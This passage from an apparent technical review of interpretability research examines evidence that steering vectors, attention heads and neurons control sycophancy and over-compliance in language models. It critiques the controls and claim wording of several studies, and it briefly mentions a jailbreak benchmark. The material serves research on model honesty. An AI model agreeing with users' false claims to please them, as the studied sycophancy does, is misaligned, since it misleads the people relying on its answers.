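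As a positive control, Alam zeroed the heads that the same procedure selects when the fair and unfair labels are swapped. This shifted the answers consistently in one direction in both models, so the code and sample size were adequate to detect an effect. The shift is weaker evidence that these particular heads are special, because in Qwen the resulting rate fell well within the random range. Under one reading of the method, Qwen's bias heads also had much the same effect as these opposite heads.

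The failure to replicate has other possible explanations. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original dataset, and ran the models at reduced numerical precision. Alam also replaced the judge model with rules applied to the first 250 characters of each answer, which agreed with one person's labels on 87% of 120 answers. The overlap between the label and the group words doesn't depend on these choices, except that a different judge might label some answers differently. The original method also uses the same label to select heads and measure success, so a change in how answers are phrased could count as less bias.

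### Agreement with both sides of a topic

When an intervention reduces agreement, the researcher also has to find out which kinds of agreement it reduces. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by presenting both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For example, a user says in one conversation that cats are better pets than dogs, says the opposite in another, and each time asks whether the model agrees. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation.

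Testing whether the model agrees with both sides of a topic separates sycophancy from a stable opinion, since the two can look the same when only one side is tested. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but agreed with the reverse only 16% of the time, which suggests a stable preference for books. By contrast, it endorsed cats in 100% of trials and dogs in 95%. Buchan classified a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, and seven topics met this threshold.

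The steering direction was the average state before disagreeing answers minus the average state before agreeing ones, at layer 8. It could work in any of three ways:

| Hypothesis | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is specific to sycophancy | Falls | Stays the same |
| The direction produces uniform disagreement | Falls | Falls equally |
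| The direction is general, but some agreement is easier to shift | Falls | Falls by a different amount |

Testing only false statements could not distinguish these hypotheses. The model agreed with false factual claims less than 6% of the time before steering, so there was almost no agreement to reduce and any direction would have looked precise.

Adding the direction at a strength of 2 lowered agreement on sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. The 96% baseline matches the average for five of the six true statements. The sixth, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, had a baseline of 55%, and the fall across all six was 20%. The gap between the changes in the two kinds of agreement was 75 points, compared with 7 for a random direction tested on some of the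 items. The text remained mostly coherent at a strength of 2 but broke down at a strength of 4.

The fall in agreement with true statements is good evidence against the first hypothesis. Buchan also rejects uniform disagreement, because the two kinds of agreement started at similar rates and fell by very different amounts. That inference is less secure, because similar rates near 100% can come from very different logit margins. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 3 logits for cats and by 9 for the round Earth. The model then agrees 95% and 99.99% of the time, a difference that 20 trials can barely detect. A uniform push of 5 logits toward "no" lowers agreement to 12% for cats and 98% for the Earth. Measuring the logits before and after steering would settle the question. Buchan notes that agreeing with both sides may be a sign of shallow agreement rather than of sycophancy itself.

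The comparison also mixes sycophancy with topic, since six of the seven sycophantic topics are matters of taste and all of the true statements are matters of fact. Across the six topics of everyday taste, agreement with the first side averaged 95% and fell by 92%. If that average covers all six, agreement that books are better than movies fell from 90% to no more than 46%, even though it was a stable opinion by Buchan's own test. So the direction may shift opinions in general more easily than facts.

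Buchan also found that the states before the two kinds of agreement occupied different regions of activation space, and that the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that the model represents a distinction that the steering direction can't exploit. Topic could again explain the separation, because one group of states came from prompts about pets, drinks and seasons and the other from prompts about vaccines and the moon landing. The control doesn't rule this out, because it split the states at random and so mixed the topics. Splitting the opinion topics into two groups would show how far apart the states for different topics are when both groups involve sycophancy.

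As in the bias-head audit, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Without the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. Steering at half the strength then lowered agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with 97% under the friendly prompt. Each figure comes from about 30 answers. Buchan's study is a single-author case study of one model. In Mistral-7B, the same method lowered agreement on sycophantic topics only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

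### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about separating these behaviors. In template-based conversations, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true, which distinguishes genuine from sycophantic agreement, and whether the reply praised the user. To avoid mistaking ignorance for deference, they used only questions that the model answered correctly and confidently when no user view was given, including in at least 80% of 50 sampled answers.

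Some replies opened with a neutral remark, such as "That's a passable question", where others had praise. This controlled for the extra sentence that praise adds. Other examples used misleading words, such as "terribly" in the compliment "terribly effective" and "perfectly" in "perfectly adequate", which isn't a compliment.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout. The team then steered along each direction and computed a selectivity ratio:

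$$s = \frac{|\text{change in the target behavior}|}{|\text{largest change in another behavior}|}$$

For sycophantic agreement, the average ratio was 23 in Qwen3-30B and 6.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. For praise, it was 22 and 37, respectively. The team concludes that the three behaviors can be steered independently.

The evidence is fairly strong for praise, but the paper's description of its controlled test shows a flaw in the evidence for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers only tried to increase sycophantic agreement and decrease genuine agreement. A single direction for general agreement would give the same results. Adding it would make the model accept false claims while agreement with true claims stayed at its maximum, and subtracting it would make the model reject true claims while agreement with false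 ones stayed near zero.

Their test on 2,451 more natural questions is more informative, because they steered both ways and neither rate started at a limit. The model initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction changed these rates by −4.5 and −0.2 points, and subtracting the genuine direction changed them by −0.2 and −0.9. The paper reports a selectivity of about 26 for the sycophantic direction. But relative to the starting rates, that direction reduced agreement with misinformation by 9% and agreement with true claims by 3%, a ratio of only about 3. The genuine direction looks more selective on this measure, since it reduced agreement with true claims by 15% and agreement with misinformation by 0.4%. Each direction mainly affected its own kind of agreement, which a single agreement direction would not explain.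 However, the 0.2-point changes amount to about five answers each.

The two studies are compatible because they built their directions differently. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, so the direction includes whatever sycophantic and genuine agreement share. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with answers that lacked it, including genuine agreement, which removes part of that shared component. Vennemeyer and colleagues also read the state at the end of the reply, while Buchan read it before the reply began. Buchan steered at layer 8, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for the two kinds of agreement nearly coincide in early layers and that selective steering begins around layer 20 in their models.

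Separate directions may therefore exist even though the usual way of computing a sycophancy direction doesn't isolate one. A direct test would be to compute both kinds of direction in the same model and steer positively and negatively along each. It would need questions on which the model sometimes accepts false claims and sometimes rejects true ones, so that both rates can rise or fall.

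## Tests on new prompts, tasks and models

A direction can outperform every matched null, and its effect can persist after controls for length, topic and first word, even if it works only on prompts like those researchers used to find it. The claim that a model has an agreement heuristic covers a wider range of prompts, because users state their views in many ways and on many subjects. Researchers test this broader claim by applying the same intervention to prompts that differ from the original ones in a known way.

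| What is new | Example for agreement | Explanation that a success makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The same template with fresh questions | The component stood out by chance |
| Wording | "Hydrogen, surely?" instead of "I believe the answer is (B)" | The component detects a stock phrase |
| Answer format | A written paragraph instead of a letter | The component favors one letter or first word |
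| Domain or language | History instead of science, or Spanish instead of English | The component depends on the subject or on English words |
| Model | A model from another developer | The component is a quirk of one training run |

Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions when scoring a probe, but this covers only the first row. A new answer format is harder to test because it requires a judge's ratings instead of the logit margin.

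To test a finding on an unrelated model, researchers repeat the original search and check whether it finds a component with the same effect. They can't just test the neuron at the same position, because neuron 4,146 in layer 16 of one model doesn't correspond to neuron 4,146 in layer 16 of the other. But models fine-tuned from the same base keep their neurons in the same positions, so researchers can test the same neuron in each.

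### Freezing the intervention

A test of generalization is most convincing when the experimenter can't adjust anything after seeing the new results:

1. Fix the component or direction, the layer, the token positions and the strength, using only the original prompts.
2. Write down the expected sign and rough size of the effect, and name some prompts on which nothing should happen.
3. Run the frozen intervention on the new prompts together with a new set of matched nulls.
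4. Report how the effect varies across inputs, including the share that move the wrong way, as well as the average.

The nulls need rerunning because a generic disturbance can matter more in one setting than in another. Suppose steering raises agreement by 15 points both on letter answers and on paragraphs. If random directions reach 4 points on letters and 14 on paragraphs, only the letter result is well above its null. Steering at "the same strength" can mean keeping the vector's length fixed or keeping it fixed relative to the activations. If activations on the new prompts are twice as long, a vector of fixed length is half as large relative to them, so the experimenter should decide beforehand which measure to hold constant.

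### The cue without the familiar wording

A heuristic should act wherever its cue appears, even in unfamiliar wording, and stay inactive where only the familiar wording appears. For agreement, a crossed design gives four kinds of prompt:

| | The user gives a view on the question | The user gives no view on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | "I believe the answer is (B)" | "My quiz partner's catchphrase is 'I believe the answer is (B)'" |
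| Unfamiliar wording | "Hydrogen, surely?" | "Take your time with this one" |

A component that represents the user's view should be active on the prompts in the left column, while a phrase detector should be active on those in the top row. If the component does represent the user's view, setting it to its no-view value should reduce the model's agreement with "Hydrogen, surely?" and change nothing when the user only mentions the catchphrase.

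The catchphrase prompt needs a separate check, because the model might treat the quotation as advice. If the catchphrase shifts the unmodified model toward (B), the cue isn't really absent.

Chen and colleagues tested part of this prediction by having the user describe hydrogen instead of naming it, and most of the influential early heads stayed the same. A prompt that contains the phrase but expresses no view would test the rest.

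### The hallucination-neuron claim

A series of studies on hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, shows how difficult it is to judge generalization. In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues argued in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. They studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

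The team sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$, they measured its share of the MLP's output while the model wrote the answer:

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activity, $w_j$ is the vector it writes to the stream per unit of activity, and $m$ is the MLP's whole output. They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights, whose larger contributions predict false answers. In Gemma-3-4B, this left about 35 of 348,160 neurons.

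The frozen classifiers worked on some new questions and models. On biomedical questions, they detected false answers with 66 to 76% accuracy, compared with 53 to 67% for classifiers built on random neurons. They also scored above chance on the base versions of the chat models. But on questions about invented things, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier was right only 43% of the time, compared with 51% for random neurons.

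To test influence, the team multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured compliance on four benchmarks:

- FalseQA, in which questions rest on a false premise.
- FaithEval, in which the prompt supplies false information.
- A sycophancy test, in which the user doubts a correct answer.
- A jailbreak test, which pairs harmful requests with text meant to get around the model's refusals.

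Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four, though not always steadily. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell. This transfer is demanding because the team had selected the neurons on trivia questions with no false premises, objections or harmful requests.

Gao and colleagues describe no random-neuron control for the scaling, so we can't tell how much scaling other neurons would change compliance. However, general damage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A damaged model should follow the supplied information less accurately, which lowers its compliance score on FaithEval, and correct fewer false premises, which raises its score on FalseQA. But the two scores generally moved together. The label "compliance" is less certain, because FaithEval asks the model to answer from the supplied text, so a higher score there may reflect ordinary instruction-following.

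### Two follow-up studies

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi trained similar classifiers in six domains on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

Their domains also differ in answer format, which could explain much of the gap. Trivia answers are free text, the legal and science sets are multiple choice, and the financial, moral and code sets require one of a few labels. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that these two domains share logical reasoning, but their shared multiple-choice format could also explain the result.

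Format could explain why some classifiers did worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so reversing its predictions would have given 0.790. This could happen if the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" answers on code and mostly "no" answers on moral questions. A classifier that only detected an upcoming "yes" would then predict errors on code but correct answers on moral questions.

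Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons in three of the models, on 200 new questions per domain. Zeroing them changed the error rate by 0.0019, or about seven answers in 3,600, and scaling random neurons had essentially no effect. This is good evidence that the selected neurons don't control factual errors in these models, but it doesn't contradict the original causal claim, which is about over-compliance. Gao and colleagues tuned their selection to favor sets of neurons whose suppression left trivia performance intact, so a small effect on factual errors is roughly what we should expect.

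In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, reported a significant causal effect in two related 4-billion-parameter models and described it as confirming the original claim. Their figures show accuracy on trivia questions for Gemma 3 and on biomedical questions for MedGemma:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
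| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

The measured behavior is again accuracy rather than over-compliance. The result also doesn't fit a claim that these neurons cause false answers, because removing them should then raise accuracy, and it fell. Doubling them lowered accuracy too. In Gemma 3, the part of the effect that changes direction between removal and doubling is 0.9 points, while both changes share a loss of 1.5 points, which looks more like general damage. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rule out such damage.

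Their significance tests compare zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model intact. The result is less impressive when compared with zeroing random neurons. In Gemma 3, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction. The team also selected neurons with any nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight predicts correct answers, so removing it could easily reduce accuracy.

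The results could be consistent with the over-compliance claim. Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal to answer as incorrect, so a less compliant model that admitted ignorance more often would lose accuracy. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would test this explanation. Without those counts, the study does not confirm that the neurons cause over-compliance.

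Its evidence about detection is more useful. A classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, which fits the idea that changes of format, more than changes of subject, caused the failures in April. The list of selected neurons was much less stable. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selected set. The penalty tends to keep one of several similar neurons somewhat arbitrarily, so a slightly different sample can produce a different list. Classifiers trained on biomedical questions and on web search questions shared no selected neurons, yet each scored above chance on the other's questions (0.646 and 0.809), so different lists of neurons are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

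### Averages that conceal opposite effects

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about traits or opinions, and two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each input, they measured steerability, the slope of the logit margin as steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5.

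Every behavior had some inputs that moved the wrong way, and for several behaviors nearly half did. Part of the reason was that the vectors also affected which letter or word the model favored. Let $b$ be the slope due to the trait and $t$ the slope due to a preference for the letter A:

$$\text{slope} = \begin{cases} b + t & \text{if the trait's option is A} \\ b - t & \text{if it is B} \end{cases}$$

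If $b$ is 1 and $t$ is 2, half the inputs have a slope of 3 and half a slope of −1. Steering then backfires on half the questions, even though the average slope of 1 suggests modest success. This kind of bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they computed the vectors. It explained much of the variation for some behaviors and little for others.

They also tested the vectors under new instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Behaviors that were easy to steer originally tended to stay easy, with rank correlations of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, although average steerability fell. A high rank correlation doesn't show that an effect kept its size. For that, they compared a frozen vector with one computed in the new setting:

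$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{\text{slope in setting B with the vector from setting A}}{\text{slope in setting B with the vector from setting B}}$$

This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, though the relationship was weak. Steerability was also correlated between the two models, at 0.769 on the original prompts. Each model had its own vectors, so this result applies to the method used to make them. The correlation could be partly due to quirks of the datasets that affected both models.

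Some of the variation is predictable from the activations used to compute the vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, examined 36 of these behaviors in the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the two groups were further apart along the steering direction, relative to their spread:

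$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. They pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector's success doesn't show that the model uses that exact direction.

### Which styles steer reliably

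Multiple-choice results may not carry over to written answers. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors in free text, always at layer 15, and used a judge model to score the answers out of 100. Personality traits averaged 90.8 with steering and 87.9 when the prompt asked for them instead. Imitations of public figures scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting.

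Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change dispositions but can't supply knowledge. The low score for public figures fits this, but the order of the other categories is unclear. Personality traits score far above character types such as pirates in the comparison with prompting, but Bas and Novak report that character types and formatting reach the higher peaks in the strength experiment. Average coherence was also only 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting, so a high trait score did not always mean a usable answer.

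One study found no relationship between the gap separating positive from negative examples and steering success (correlation −0.045). This seems to conflict with Braun's result, but Braun divided the gap by the spread and measured letter choices. Testing both measures on the same written answers would show which difference matters.

In a design closer to a frozen test, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tuned the steering strength on one set of questions, then scored written answers to a different set on a scale of 0 to 4. They set targets at three levels, from a broad style, such as being more redundant, to a way of expressing it, such as immediately restating a point, to an exact marker, such as "(i.e.,". The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over eight language-feature targets at each level.

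| Target | No steering | Difference of means | Vector trained by optimization | Request in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad style | 1.16 | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| Manner of expression | 0.95 | 2.70 | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Exact marker | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.07 | 2.85 |

The difference of means worked well for broad styles and not at all for exact markers. The two other models had a similar pattern. The trained vector partly succeeded, so a failed difference of means doesn't prove that no effective direction exists. The contrast between broad styles and exact markers also matters for tests on new prompts, because counting one marker could miss a real change in redundancy, and producing the marker wouldn't show that a direction controls redundancy in general.

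### Reading a failure to transfer

When a frozen component has no effect in a new setting, the original claim may be false, it may be true only within narrower limits, or the model may produce the style by a different mechanism in that setting. Three further experiments can distinguish these possibilities.

The first repeats the original test on new questions of the same kind, with matched nulls. If the effect doesn't reappear, the original result was probably due to chance or to how the researchers selected the component. If it does, the claim holds at least for that kind of prompt.

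The second check is whether the cue still changes the style in the new setting. If a stated view shifts letter answers but not written paragraphs, there is no effect in the paragraphs for the component to mediate. The conclusion should then be narrower: the component mediates agreement in letter answers. This check also needs prompts on which the rate can either rise or fall.

If the cue still works but the frozen component doesn't carry its effect, the third experiment is to search for a component in the new setting and test both components in both settings. For example, restoring head A to its no-view value might remove 70% of the view's effect on letters and 5% of its effect on paragraphs, while restoring head B removes 5% on letters and 60% on paragraphs. That would be good evidence that the two settings use different mechanisms. If restoring B also removed 70% of the effect on letters,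 A and B might be parts of one mechanism, and the first search may have found only one of them.

For directions, relative steerability helps with the same decision. If the frozen vector has a slope near zero and a newly computed vector has a large one, the style is steerable in the new setting along a different direction. If both slopes are near zero, their ratio is uninformative, and the method may be unable to steer that style there. The frozen vector may also have failed because the steering strength was too low or the relevant token was at a different position. The experimenter can test other strengths and positions, but should report any success as a new result that still needs testing on fresh prompts.

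The hallucination-neuron studies did not run the first of these experiments. Both follow-ups changed how they selected neurons and measured accuracy instead of compliance, so neither can show whether the December claim is false or true only in a narrow set of cases. A direct test would select neurons by the original rule, keep that selection fixed, and repeat the scaling on new questions from the four benchmarks. It would also scale many random sets of neurons from the same layers for comparison, and count refusals and broken answers separately.

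## When the tests disagree, and how claims are graded

Two sound experiments can support opposite conclusions about the same component, even with the same prompts, often because they measure different things. A probe may predict agreement almost perfectly at a layer where steering has no effect, or patching a group of heads may restore an answer while ablating them changes nothing. Each of the common conflicts below has several possible causes, which a further experiment can distinguish.

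### Readable but not steerable

Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in several parts of two small models. In Gemma-3-4B, probes reached 97.3% accuracy on MLP outputs and higher accuracy on the residual stream. They then steered each kind of site along its probe's direction and measured how often the model dropped a correct answer after the user objected.

| What the team steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
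|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Llama, only the attention heads clearly outperformed a random direction. The Gemma result is weaker than it looks. Its percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, in which case the model abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. The rise in accuracy after the objection, from 42.6% to 53.6%, is more convincing.

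Genadi and colleagues conclude that attention heads offer better control than the other sites. But heads write to the residual stream, so whatever steering adds to a head's output also ends up there. Some change to the stream must therefore work equally well, but the probe's direction is not that change. The comparison was also uneven, because the team searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength for attention, but mostly steered one layer at a time elsewhere.

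To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could record what the steered heads add to the stream and split it into a part along the probe's direction and a remainder. Adding each part separately, at its original size, would show which one changes the answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found a sharper version of the conflict. Qwen3-4B filled in a five-line template: it added four numbers, stated whether the total was even or odd, and ended with a yes-or-no verdict. At every token before the verdict, the team computed the model's current preference:

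$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

Each probability covers complete phrases that would state that answer. In the main tests, the preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. The team then looked for attention heads whose outputs predicted δ. The best heads' outputs correlated with δ at 0.89 to 0.97, depending on the template.

Steering those heads along directions fitted to δ moved it by an average of 0.026 in the intended direction, while steering randomly chosen heads the same way moved it by 0.070. The medians were almost equal, so the random heads weren't reliably better, but the most readable heads had no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many heads share the information and that a head's readability is a poor guide to its influence.

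The test may also have been too weak to find an influential head. Even steering the whole residual stream at layer 24 moved δ by only 0.115, compared with an average margin of about 2.58, and changed no final answers. Without an intervention that does change answers, we can't tell whether the model doesn't use the signal or the steering was too small. The template may also explain the lack of effect, because the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line above the verdict and can work out the verdict from that line whatever the experimenter does to its current state.

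A better test would start steering before the model writes that line and increase the strength until steering the residual stream changes some verdicts. Comparing the best reader heads with random heads at equal strength would be informative only under those conditions.

### No effect when removed, a clear effect when patched

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, April 2026), a single-author preprint, contains the opposite kind of conflict, in which one intervention works and another fails. Pandey studied models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and argues that they use the same heads for sycophancy and lying. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is correct. In the main "lying" prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true.

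Pandey ranked the heads for each task by how much their average output differed between false and true claims. The tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. This overlap is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because both comparisons contrast falsehood with truth, not agreeing with disagreeing.

Pandey interprets the shared heads as carrying a signal that the claim is wrong, so removing them should make the model agree more. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing 13 heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. But in Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, which doesn't fit this interpretation.

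The methods conflict in the two 70-billion-parameter models. Pandey copied heads' outputs from the true-claim run into the false-claim run, and the patching columns below give the share of the difference between the runs that this restored. In the ablation columns, positive numbers are evidence that the model needs the heads.

| Model | Patching, shared heads | Patching, random heads | Mean ablation, shared heads | Mean ablation, random heads |
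|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey attributes the failed ablations in the Llama models mainly to redundancy. The 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are about 1% of the total, so other heads could take over through self-repair. That is plausible, but redundancy would produce an effect near zero, and −20.1% is a sizable effect in the wrong direction. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey also argues that agreement had little room to change because the model agreed with only 3.5% of wrong claims to begin with. But the ablation was supposed to raise agreement, which had plenty of room to rise. Removing the sycophancy direction from the model's whole residual stream raised it by 27 points.

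The null result for Llama-3.1 may hide a real effect. Ablation changed the model's agreement rate by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to 17. That interval includes the 10.5-point rise that Pandey got by removing the direction from the stream, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Pandey also calls the heads causally sufficient, but restoring them by patching recovered only about 13% of the difference in each Llama model.

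The two interventions may also have differed in size. If the average used for ablation covers true and false claims equally, it lies halfway between the two values that patching exchanges, so ablation makes only half the change. The next experiment should use the same values in both directions, by copying the heads' false-claim outputs into the true-claim run and measuring the logit margin. Repeating the swap with suspected backups included would test for OR-gate redundancy.

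Pandey's results for opinions show another way evidence about heads can conflict. When users stated views on matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza, many of the same heads again ranked near the top in five models. But the direction for opinions was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness, with cosines below 0.14. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks shifted the margin by 0.25 toward agreement in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.17 away from it in Llama-3.3-70B. The margin did not clearly shift in Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B agreed with everything both before and after zeroing.

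A high rank on two tasks therefore doesn't show that a head does the same thing in both. The near-zero cosine is also hard to interpret, because Pandey built the opinion direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement and the factual one by contrasting false claims with true ones. The cosine would be meaningful if both directions contrasted agreement with disagreement. For now, the evidence supports a claim about how these heads respond to false statements, but not about agreement in general.

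### Unrelated directions that reduce the same style

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, compared a vector made for sycophancy with vectors made for another purpose. They computed the sycophancy vector from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. The other vectors came from an existing library of roles. Each is the difference between a model's average state when playing a role and its state as the default assistant. These role vectors were made without sycophancy labels, but the team did use such labels to choose the steering strength.

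For each philosophy question in the test, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two options. The table gives the change in the logit margin for the option matching the user's opinion and the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose it.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: margin | Gemma 2 27B: rate | Qwen 3 32B: margin | Qwen 3 32B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
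| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors had 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the margin in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, but the Gemma figure is better supported. Random vectors varied so much in Qwen that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Qwen's Judge vector also had 86% of the targeted vector's effect on the margin but only about a fifth of its effect on the model's choices.

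All the role vectors were nearly orthogonal to the targeted one, with cosines below 0.17 in size. They can still change the same style if each overlaps a little with the gradient of the style score. For any set of $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, the angles $\theta_i$ with that gradient satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos^2\theta_i \le 1$$

As many as 100 such directions can therefore each have a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. They would all change the style equally, and a researcher who found only one of them might call it "the sycophancy direction". Evidence that a direction is sufficient to change a style can't show that it is the only one that does, and the same is true of heads and neurons.

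The role vectors' small overlap with the targeted vector doesn't explain why they reduced sycophancy in Gemma. The targeted vector points toward sycophancy, and the three role vectors' cosines with it were zero or slightly positive. Any overlap would therefore have slightly increased sycophancy, so under the linear approximation the reduction must have come from the part of each role vector orthogonal to the targeted vector.

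Kelkar and colleagues caution that finding separate directions doesn't establish that the mechanisms are separate. Both vectors are added at the same layer, and later layers might convert them into the same signal. To test this, a researcher could steer with the Skeptic vector while holding a later component at its unsteered value, then do the same with the targeted vector. If both effects disappear, both depend on that component. If only one disappears, the vectors act at least partly through different routes.

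### Matching the wording to the evidence

Many of these conflicts come from describing a result more strongly than the experiment allows. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to justify some common wordings. In it, C is a component and the style is agreement with a stated view.

| Wording | Least evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Agreement is decodable at C" | A probe that works on new questions and beats both shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the text | Whether the model uses the information |
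| "C can shift agreement" | Changing C alters agreement more than matched nulls do, in coherent answers | Whether C has this effect in ordinary conversations |
| "C contributes to agreement" | Removing C's normal output weakens agreement more than removing matched components does, with coherent answers | Whether C responds to the user's view |
| "C mediates the effect of the stated view" | Swaps between prompts that differ only in the view recover more of the effect than matched swaps do, with controls for letter, length and wording | Whether C computes the signal or passes it on, and what other routes exist |
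| "C is the mechanism of agreement" | All of the above, plus joint ablations, tests of named alternatives, an account of what C computes, and success on new wordings and answer formats | Alternatives that nobody has tested |

By this standard, Zhang and colleagues' results justify "decodable at" for the heads they found. Kelkar and colleagues' results justify "can shift" for the vectors they tested, more securely in Gemma than in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, the heads Pandey studied contribute to *resisting* agreement. None of these studies justifies "the mechanism", which is a claim about every alternative as well as about C. In practice, researchers can establish it only relative to a stated set of alternatives, such as all the other heads in the model.

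### Published standards

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things before making a causal claim. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The *intervention class* is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that researchers can't tell apart with the available evidence. They illustrate the last idea with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

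For the agreement heuristic, the estimand could be the average change in the margin between the correct letter and the user's letter when C takes its no-view value. The intervention class would be swaps of C's output at the last prompt token between prompts with and without a view. After a successful swap, at least three explanations remain in the equivalence class: C computes the user's view, C relays a view computed earlier, or C responds to the second mention of the letter B. Having the user describe the answer without naming its letter would rule out the last one. The estimand is *identifiable* if every explanation still in the class gives it the same value.

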